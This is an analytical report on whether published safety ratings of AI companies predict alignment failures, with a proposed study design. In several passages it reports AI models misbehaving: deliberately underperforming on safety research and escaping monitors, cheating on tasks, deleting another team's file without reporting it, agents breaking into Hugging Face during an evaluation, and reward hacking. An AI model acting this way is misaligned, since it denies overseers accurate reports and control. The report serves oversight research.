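Safety culture makes up a small part of these scores. The closest indicator is "reporting culture", one of four in the governance domain. If reviewers weighted the four equally, this indicator would account for 1/24 of the overall score. A company that raised its grade on it from an F to an A would gain about 0.17 points overall, less than the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

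The evidence for this indicator is also thin. The Institute's best practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. None of the nine company entries contains such a survey. Most list disputes that reached the press or the courts, some of which have little to do with AI safety. Google DeepMind's entry includes a Google sales employee's claim that she faced retaliation after reporting a manager's sexual misconduct. A tribunal dismissed the claim. OpenAI's entry is more relevant, as it covers the dismissal of an executive who had opposed a planned erotic feature in ChatGPT. The company cited sexual discrimination as the reason.

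The Institute found no public reports of whistleblowing or retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some reviewers thought this left little to evaluate, while others noted the absence of known retaliation.

The whistleblowing score is more systematic. The Institute rated each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, giving zero where it had no information. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta each scored between 6 and 8 for their reporting channels and for their protections against retaliation. On quality assurance, which covers whether a company checks that its whistleblowing system works, Meta scored 2 for training its staff and the other three scored 0. No company earned a point for regularly measuring what happened to reports or to the people who made them.

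The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture. Of the ten indicators in its information-sharing domain, one rewards companies for answering the Institute's survey, and another rewards them for endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the Institute organised.

### Scores for the written frameworks

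*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, considered only the frameworks, not system cards, research papers or what companies might do in private. They scored each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, depending on how fully and firmly the framework covered it. One or two researchers set the first scores, and two more checked them for consistency.

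The median company scored 18% overall, but it could score 54% by adopting the best existing provision on every criterion.

Culture makes up a tenth of the governance score, which accounts for a quarter of a company's overall score. The three culture criteria have equal weight, so raising one of them from 0% to 100% would add less than one percentage point to the overall score.

| Company | Overall | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speak-up culture |
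|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| G42 | 24% | 50% | 0% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 10% | 10% | 75% |
| Amazon | 18% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 25% | 75% | 10% |
| Magic | 11% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
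| Cohere | 8% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

Anthropic's 90% for speak-up culture shows how the scoring works. It rests on three promises in the May 2025 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic would:

- keep a process for staff to report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer;
- establish a policy that protects those who report from retaliation and sends complaints about the officer to the board;
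- avoid non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

On the researchers' scale, 90% means implementation "appears complete, robust, and mature". But the second item was a promise to write a policy, which Anthropic didn't publish until December 2025. The evidence also doesn't show how many people used the anonymous process, whether they trusted it, or what the officer did with their reports. The score is a reasonable judgement of the text, but "speak-up culture" is a misleading name for what it measures.

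OpenAI scored 25% on the same criterion because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy but doesn't promise to protect staff from retaliation. That promise is in a separate document, which the Future of Life Institute gave 10 out of 10 for its ban on retaliation. xAI scored 75% for speak-up culture in its framework, but the Institute gave its whistleblowing policy 1.0 out of 10. Across the five companies with some kind of policy in both assessments, the correlation between these two scores is −0.38. Five companies are too few for the minus sign to mean much, and the assessments are months apart. But the two scores would lead a reader to very different conclusions about how freely xAI's staff speak up.

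Stelling and colleagues warn that their scores measure whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and that a company may do more or less than it has written down. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The researchers disclosed this and published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check each of G42's scores. The scores don't cover the policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026.

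### What the rules require companies to disclose

Laws and voluntary agreements now require companies to produce some of the evidence that raters need, although much of it goes only to governments.

| Rule | Status | What companies must do | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Measure 8.3 | Voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act | Promote a healthy risk culture | The EU's AI Office |
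| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a framework and a report with each new frontier model; report critical incidents within 15 days | The public, except for incident reports, which go to the state's emergency office |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | The public, except for incident reports, which go to the state |
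| White House accord | Voluntary | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | Not yet clear |

The European code comes closest to measuring whether a safety culture works. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, and internal reporting channels that staff use and managers act on. It also lists easier steps, such as reminding workers each year of the whistleblower policy. Because these are only examples, a company could send the annual reminder and never run a survey. A company that did run one would not have to publish the results.

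SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, follow them, and explain any significant change within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues had criticised companies for weakening commitments without explanation. Google DeepMind, for example, replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". California can now fine a company up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, though the researchers note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

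The law's definition of a critical incident leaves out most everyday alignment failures. It covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 would not have qualified, and GPT-6 Astra's quiet underperformance probably wouldn't either. Outsiders will learn little even about the incidents that qualify, because California will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027.

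New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amended version sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than SB 53 does, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Future of Life Institute reports that a third state law, Illinois's SB 315, will require independent audits.

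The White House accord, signed in September 2026, is voluntary. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so companies have to choose auditors a month before they know which controls need checking. They could also meet the December deadline by signing a contract without completing an audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the lightest audit takes a few weeks to a few months.

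In October, the government's Super Intelligence Force assigned the official Emil Michael to set up mechanisms for reporting incidents, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

### Promises, practices and results

A company can promise a practice without adopting it, or adopt one that doesn't work. For example, a sentence in a company's framework shows that it promised an anonymous reporting line, while a working phone number and a trained person to answer it show that the line exists. To learn whether the line works, an outsider would need to know what share of serious problems staff report through it and how managers respond.

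The framework scores measure only what companies promise. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but Stelling and colleagues note that it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document where such results usually appear. The AI Safety Index includes more evidence of what companies do. For example, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing of a model was finished only after the model had been widely used inside the company, which was too late to catch failures that could do damage during that use.

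Some indicators in the Index measure results, such as how models score on safety benchmarks and how companies responded to known harms. These are better evidence of what the finished product is like than of whether staff could have stopped its release.

SB 53 and the framework scores also give companies conflicting incentives, because raters reward firm promises and California can fine a company for breaking them. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise replacing "will" with "may", which would lower the company's score without changing what its staff do. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places in August 2025, before SB 53 became law, so fear of fines isn't the only reason companies soften their language.

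Raters may also have less information in future. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that leading developers were disclosing less, and that independent tests did not always confirm the developers' reported results. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more would not fully solve this problem, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want auditors to see the confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on.

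### Whether the ratings anticipated known failures

A fair test of whether ratings predict failures uses only ratings published before the failures. Later editions of the AI Safety Index take account of past incidents, so they unsurprisingly give low grades to companies with well-known incidents.

The first edition came out in December 2024, before the GPT-4o and Grok failures of 2025, and graded six companies. Anthropic came top with a C, and OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) all got a D+ or lower, according to an IEEE Spectrum article reproduced in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Both failures happened at companies ranked below Anthropic, but two companies picked at random from the six would both rank below Anthropic two times in three (5/6 × 4/5 = 2/3). Meta, the only company with an F, doesn't appear among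 the known cases.

The July 2026 edition did worse. It ranked OpenAI second of nine and named it the leader in risk assessment. Two months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed the model's underperformance on safety research. OpenAI also came second in the framework scores. Its culture score there was only 20%, which fits the failure, but with so many scores it is easy to find one that fits after the event.

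The list of known failures also depends on what companies choose to disclose. OpenAI itself disclosed the underperformance, so this test penalises companies for the openness that the Index rewards. The known failures are therefore not evidence for or against the rankings.

The reviewers' written recommendations may be more useful than their grades. In the July edition, the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the report on 7 July, four days before OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face. The advice doesn't exactly match the incident, because the attack came from an evaluation and not from staff using a model in their work. But the reviewers had pointed to a real weakness in how OpenAI handled risks before release. The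 company's grade for risk assessment didn't single out that weakness, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind also received a C+.

### The case for ratings that don't predict

The raters don't present their scores as forecasts. The Future of Life Institute wants to make safety practices visible and comparable, so that companies come under pressure to improve. Stelling and colleagues add that a company can use a detailed score to see what it is missing, and that rivals can't easily call a practice impossible once one company has adopted it. Ratings also give regulators and investors a record of what each company promised. Without that record, it would be harder to show that xAI had broken a promise over Grok 4.

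Some signs suggest that companies care about the ratings. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called it a win for transparency that five leading companies had answered the Institute's survey, a first for the Index. Five also answered in 2026, though xAI stopped taking part. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework and running more evaluations. It may have made these changes anyway, because laws requiring such frameworks were coming into force.

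The general evidence that public ratings change companies' behaviour is weaker than the raters suggest. Stelling and colleagues cite four works for the claim that companies often respond to public evaluation, but one is a study of contraceptive knowledge among Nigerian teenagers. By July 2026, after three earlier editions of the Index, its reviewers had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause.

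## What outsiders could measure and how well it would predict failures

Existing ratings depend mostly on what companies publish or agree to answer. More useful indicators would describe what happened before a particular launch, such as how long testers had, what they found and how quickly somebody dealt with it. Outsiders could collect some of this now, but they would need disclosure laws or access to a company's staff and records to get the rest.

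### Indicators by the access they need

Outsiders could use public records to measure four indicators: the time between a model's final version and its launch, the amount of outside testing before launch, announced delays, and turnover among safety staff. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 has a publication date, a change log and a section on internal deployment. An outsider would also need the date the company stopped changing the model to work out how long testers had with the final version.

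Launch delays are hard to interpret. A company that postpones a launch over a safety problem has caught that problem before release, but a company with a safer model has less reason to postpone.

Turnover is a noisy measure because safety teams are small. Suppose a team has 30 members, each with a 15% chance of leaving in any year. It will typically lose four or five people a year, but it has a 7% chance of losing eight or more by chance alone. Among 14 such teams, we would expect about one a year to appear to be in crisis for this reason.

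Disclosure laws could also require companies to publish how many safety concerns staff raised and the company closed, how long it took to resolve them, and how many safety recommendations executives overruled. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to give their directors much of this information every quarter, so publishing the totals would take little extra work.

The results would depend on how companies count. Suppose staff raise ten concerns, and the company closes six of them in five days each but leaves four open for 200 days. The closed concerns took an average of five days to resolve, but all ten had been open for an average of 83 days. A company that reported only the first figure would look fast because it had ignored the hardest problems. Similarly, a count of zero overruled recommendations could mean that executives listen, or that safety staff have stopped recommending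 anything unwelcome, so companies should also publish how often safety staff recommended a delay.

With on-site access, auditors could run confidential surveys, sample documents and plant failures. They could, for example, draw 50 safety concerns at random from a company's records and check what happened to each one. If 5% of concerns had gone unanswered, the sample would include at least one of them 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

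An auditor could plant a failure by giving the company's testers a model trained to lie about finished work, then checking whether the finding reaches the person who decides on the release. One executive would need to know about the exercise so that nobody releases the model by mistake. Planting a fault is technically feasible. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, staff trained a hidden objective into a model, and three of four teams found it. But even a perfect score would leave some doubt, because a company that catches 74% of such failures would still catch ten out of ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰).

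| Access | Indicator | Step of the chain | Evidence for it | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Days from final version to launch | Detect | Indirect: one GPT-4 tester said some dangers emerged only after two months | Call a model final, then keep changing it |
| Public | Outside testing before launch | Detect | Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4; the Gujarat audits, on who picks the tester | Give testers an early snapshot or little access |
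| Public | Announced delays | Stop or fix | A few cases, such as GPT-6.1 Astra | Announce no dates, or present ordinary delays as caution |
| Public | Safety-staff turnover | Report, escalate | Individual accounts only | Change job titles or move staff between teams |
| Disclosure | Concerns raised and closed | Report | Hospital studies and company hotlines | Ask staff for trivial reports |
| Disclosure | Time to resolution | Escalate, stop or fix | Case studies, such as the alerts before the Hugging Face attack | Close concerns without fixing them |
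| Disclosure | Recommendations overruled | Stop or fix | Case studies, such as Challenger | Discourage written recommendations |
| On site | Confidential survey of testers | Report, escalate | A correlation of about 0.25 with later safety in other industries | Press staff to give good answers |
| On site | Document sampling | Report, escalate, stop or fix | Indirect: repeat readings were one part of the Gujarat reforms | Keep awkward discussions out of writing |
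| On site | Planted failures | All four | Anthropic's exercise, for detection only | Warn the testers |

The indicators that need the most access are generally harder to game, because the auditor chooses the sample or knows the right answer in advance. A count of testing days is easier to game, because a company that knew raters used it could leave a finished model untouched for a month. Kroll and colleagues identify easily gamed standards as a hazard in past disasters, along with risk management carried out for its own sake until it no longer reduces any risk.

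Measurements also go out of date at different speeds. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess governance and safety culture periodically, review a company again after a major release or serious incident, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when those assumptions stopped being true. For example, the findings from a survey of a test team would lapse if the company split up that team.

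### Measuring culture without surveys

A company with a poor culture has good reason to keep surveyors out, and its staff have reason to answer guardedly. Some researchers therefore look for traces of culture in ordinary records. *Unobtrusive Indicators of Culture for Organizations* (Reader, Gillespie and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 35 articles that had tried this and found 135 different indicators from 16 kinds of source.

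Some of these indicators measure language in annual reports, emails or employees' online reviews. A researcher might count how often reviewers use words connected with abuse of power. Others measure what an organisation does, such as how it rewards executives. An outsider can apply either kind of indicator to records from before a failure, which removes some of the hindsight that distorts investigations.

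Reader and colleagues judged that 48% of the indicators had good or promising construct validity, meaning there was evidence that they measured what their names suggest. Many of these indicators used text. Indicators based on organisational practices were less well established. This is a problem for anyone rating AI companies, because written policies and board structures are the easiest things to find out about a company.

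In a later trial, researchers combined 83 indicators to try to measure eight aspects of culture, including integrity and governance, at 312 large European companies. But indicators from the same source tended to cluster, even when they concerned different aspects. The researchers thought this was because managers and employees experience the same company differently. Averaging employee reviews and annual reports might therefore hide the disagreement between staff and management that a safety rater most needs to see.

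The trial gives little reason to expect good forecasts. Scores for customer focus had a correlation of 0.19 with the following year's return on capital, so they explained less than 4% of its variation. The overall culture score added almost nothing to a forecast based on a company's size and sector. The researchers did not compare any of the scores with accidents or scandals.

Employee reviews are also a weak source of information about pre-release testing at AI companies, because few employees do that testing. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, of whom 40 test models before release, and 5% of staff post a review each year. Only about two of the 250 reviews would come from testers, and readers couldn't tell which two. The rest would mostly concern pay, managers and working hours. A sudden rise in complaints about retaliation would still give an auditor good reason to ask questions.

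Reader and colleagues suggest that unobtrusive indicators may be most useful for studying aspects of culture on which people give biased answers, and for comparing large numbers of organisations. The first advantage also applies to AI companies, but there are too few leading developers for large comparisons.

### Estimating the failures nobody found

Comparing staff reports with an auditor's findings gives an estimate of unreported problems. In the same way, comparing the findings of two teams that test a model separately gives an estimate of the failures both missed. Suppose the internal team finds 20 alignment failures, an outside team finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The outside team found half of the internal team's 20, so it probably finds about half of all the failures in the model. Its 15 would then be half of the total:

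20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams found 25 different failures (20 + 15 − 10), which leaves about 5 of the estimated 30 unfound. Chance alone makes this figure uncertain. If the model had 30 failures, the overlap would fall between 8 and 12 about 95% of the time, so the estimate of unfound failures would range from 2 to about 10.

The calculation depends on four assumptions:

- **The teams work independently.** If they share tools or notes, they find the same failures, the overlap is too large and the estimated total is too low. If the company tells the outside team to skip known problems, the overlap is too small and the estimate is too high. An overlap of 5 would give a total of 60.
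- **For at least one team, every failure is equally easy to find.** If some failures are obvious to both teams and others are hard for both, the estimate is too low.
- **Both teams test the same version.** If the outside team has an older snapshot, some failures exist in only one of the versions, which shrinks the overlap and raises the estimate.
- **Someone matches the two lists correctly.** Treating two descriptions of one failure as separate failures raises the estimate, and merging two different failures lowers it.

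Differences in how hard failures are to find are probably the most serious problem. Suppose the model has 50 failures, 8 obvious and 42 subtle. Both teams find all 8 obvious ones. The internal team also finds 12 subtle ones and the outside team finds 7, with an expected overlap of 2 (42 × 12/42 × 7/42). The lists again contain 20 and 15 failures with 10 in common, so the formula again gives a total of 30, which implies that 5 failures remain unfound when there are actually 25.

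Software engineers have tried using capture-recapture to estimate the number of programming errors. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* compared several versions of the method with real inspection data and found that they tended to underestimate the number of defects, especially with fewer than four inspectors. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* warns that estimates can also be extremely high or low, so a manager can't easily tell whether to trust a particular estimate.

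*A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) recommends a version that uses a correction called the jackknife to allow for some defects being harder to find than others. In its simplest form for two teams, the jackknife takes the total number of failures found and adds half the number that only one team found. Here that gives 25 + 15/2 = 32.5, still far below 50, because two lists contain too little information to show how difficulty varies. The same researchers tried to correct new estimates using the errors in earlier ones, but this had theoretical limitations, which they also saw in their data. An auditor can't assume that a correction that worked for one model will work for the next.

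For these reasons, an outsider should usually treat the estimate as a minimum. Both teams should give their lists to a third party before seeing each other's. Otherwise, the company could create a reassuring overlap by telling the outside team what to look for. No version of the method can count failures that neither team could have found.

### Choosing an outcome to predict

Researchers can't test any indicator without a measure of which releases went wrong. The newest candidate is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so they stay out of training data.

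*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a cheating test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, in which Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The table shows nine of the 20 models tested.

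| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Company culture probably isn't the main cause of differences in these rates, because they range from 8.0% to 62.8% among Google's models alone, while Google's best model is only about 7 percentage points behind OpenAI's best. Google's safety culture is very unlikely to have changed that much between Gemini 3.8 and Gemini 4, so differences in size, training data or training methods probably explain most of the gap.

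Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so small differences between models may be due to chance. The ranking also depends on the hazard. Google had some of the strongest models on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports scores of 2.3% and 2.5% for the two best, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon. An outsider could make either OpenAI or Google look like the careful company by choosing the outcome after seeing both rankings.

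Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and keeps editorial control, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, according to his website. A researcher using the test results to judge OpenAI's culture would want someone with no such tie to repeat a sample of the tests, although the tie doesn't show that the results favour OpenAI.

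Other tests of cheating give very different figures. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, and it treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.5 in 54 (11.4%) and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The gap between the two OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, while the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (MIRI, 2026), citing METR's work, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early set of programming tasks called MirrorCode. A comparison between companies is fair only if every model attempts the same tasks.

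Measurement errors can also differ between models, because a model that hides its cheating well will fool more monitors. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into coding tasks and automatically detects when a model uses one, so it doesn't rely on human inspectors or AI judges. It also tests whether instructions can prevent a model from using exploits that the instruction writer didn't anticipate. It can't measure cheating that doesn't use the planted shortcuts, so it works best alongside a broader search.

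Reports from users cover a wider range of behaviour. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, from sources such as GitHub and the forum Hacker News. An AI classifier rated 739 of them, about a fifth, as significant or severe. Nobody has verified the incidents. A popular product will also attract more reports than an obscure one with the same faults.

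A deeper problem with judging an organisation by any of these outcomes is that the number of failures in a released model depends both on how many the company's training produced and on what share the company caught. Suppose one company trains a model with 10 alignment failures and catches 3, so 7 remain at release. Another trains a more ambitious model with 40 failures and catches 32, so 8 remain. The first company's model looks slightly better, even though the second company caught 80% of its failures and the first only 30%.

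Users may reasonably prefer the model with seven failures, but someone studying release practices needs to know what share of failures was caught before release. Calculating that share requires an estimate of how many failures existed before anybody looked. Teams whose searches overlap can provide a rough estimate, and planted failures can provide an exact one for the kinds of failure planted.

### Too few companies and too many indicators

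Suppose researchers rank five companies twice, once by an indicator and once by the share of failures each company catches. If the indicator is unrelated to that share, it is equally likely to rank the companies in any of the 120 possible orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1).

The two rankings would then match perfectly with probability 1/120. A two-sided test also counts a perfect reversal, so p = 2/120 ≈ 0.017, which is below the usual 5% limit. If two neighbouring companies swap places, the rank correlation falls to 0.9. There are four ways for this to happen, so five orders give a correlation of at least 0.9, and another five give −0.9 or lower. The result is

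p = 10/120 ≈ 0.083

With five companies, only a perfect rank correlation is statistically significant. With nine, the number in the AI Safety Index, the correlation would have to be about 0.70 to be significant, nearly three times the 0.25 typically found for culture scores in other industries.

A perfect correlation is weaker evidence when researchers have tried many indicators. If they tested 20 indicators that were unrelated to the outcome and to each other, they would have a 29% chance of finding at least one that ranked the five companies in the correct order or its exact reverse (1 − (59/60)²⁰).

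Counting releases instead of companies gives researchers more data. Five companies with eight releases each would provide 40 observations. But releases from the same company share staff, tools, training data and often a base model, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Gray Swan's reports on Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon are dated 10, 12 and 18 November. If those models shared a fault from training, researchers who treated them as independent would count one mistake three times.

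A standard formula shows how much this matters. Let k be the number of companies, m the number of releases from each, and ρ the correlation between the outcomes of two releases from the same company. For comparisons between companies, the equivalent number of independent releases is

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With five companies, eight releases each and a correlation of ρ = 0.3 between releases from the same company, the 40 releases provide about as much information as 13 independent ones. Adding more releases from these companies soon stops helping, because the equivalent number of independent releases can't exceed the number of companies divided by ρ, which is about 17 here.

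Researchers can partly avoid this limit by comparing launches by the same company. For example, they could check whether OpenAI's launches with long testing periods had fewer escapes than its launches with short ones. Any lasting feature of OpenAI would affect both groups equally. This method works for indicators that change from launch to launch, such as testing time, but not for those that rarely change, such as who has a veto.

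Comparing releases within one company can still be misleading. If managers allow more time for the models that worry them most, longer testing will be associated with more missed failures, even though the extra time helps. Companies also change between releases. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy after its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, so a launch in 2026 differed from that one in the tests used as well as the number of testing days.

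### A study that would test the indicators

A fair test would fix the indicators in advance, record them before each launch and then count escapes over a set period. It could work as follows:

1. The researchers publish a short list of indicators, the formula for each, and a definition of a serious escape. Five would be enough, for example the number of days testers had with the final version, the share of the outside team's findings that the company already knew about, the average age of safety concerns, testers' answers about what happened to their last objection, and the share of planted failures that reached the person deciding on the release.
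2. Before each launch, an auditor records the values and gives a sealed copy to someone outside the study. Neither the company nor the public sees the scores until the counting period ends.
3. For 180 days after launch, an outside team spends the same number of hours testing every model. It also collects user reports and the company's own disclosures.
4. A panel that hasn't seen the indicators decides which findings are alignment failures, how serious they are, and whether they existed at launch.
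5. The researchers compare forecasts based on the indicators with forecasts based on simpler facts, such as the company's past escapes, the model's capabilities and its number of users.

The length of the counting period matters because some failures not caught before release become known only weeks later. OpenAI published its findings on GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance 62 days after releasing the model, so a 30-day count would have missed this failure. The outside team would need access to each model for the full period, even if the company replaced it sooner.

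Giving the outside team equal time to test each company's models keeps candid companies from looking worse, as they would if the study counted the failures that companies disclosed themselves. The panel could count those disclosures separately, and the main comparison could use only the outside team's findings.

The comparison with simpler facts fills a gap in the research on nuclear plants, which did not show whether culture surveys gave regulators more information than a plant's past record. One way to score the forecasts is to average the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, which is 1 for a release with a serious escape and 0 for one without. A lower average is better. If 30% of releases have a serious escape, a forecaster who always predicts 30% will average 0.21 (0.3 × 0.7). An indicator is worth collecting for forecasting only if it brings the average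 below what the simpler facts achieve.

Even a well-designed study would be slow. Detecting a correlation of 0.25 requires about 123 independent observations, and five companies with eight releases each a year would take a little over three years to produce them. Dependence between releases would lengthen the study, and by the time it finished, the companies might train and test their models quite differently.

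Planted failures would produce results sooner. If auditors planted 10 a year at each of the five companies, they would have 50 results after one year, each showing which step of the chain had failed. Results from the same company would also be correlated, and a planted failure is only a substitute for a real one. But nuclear safety researchers also studied a substitute, unplanned shutdowns, because meltdowns were too rare.

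Companies would have to agree to take part, and those that did would probably be the more careful ones. The study would then compare good companies with slightly better ones, which would make useful indicators look weak. A regulator could avoid this by making participation a legal requirement. Without that, the researchers should at least name the companies that refused and collect the public indicators for them anyway.
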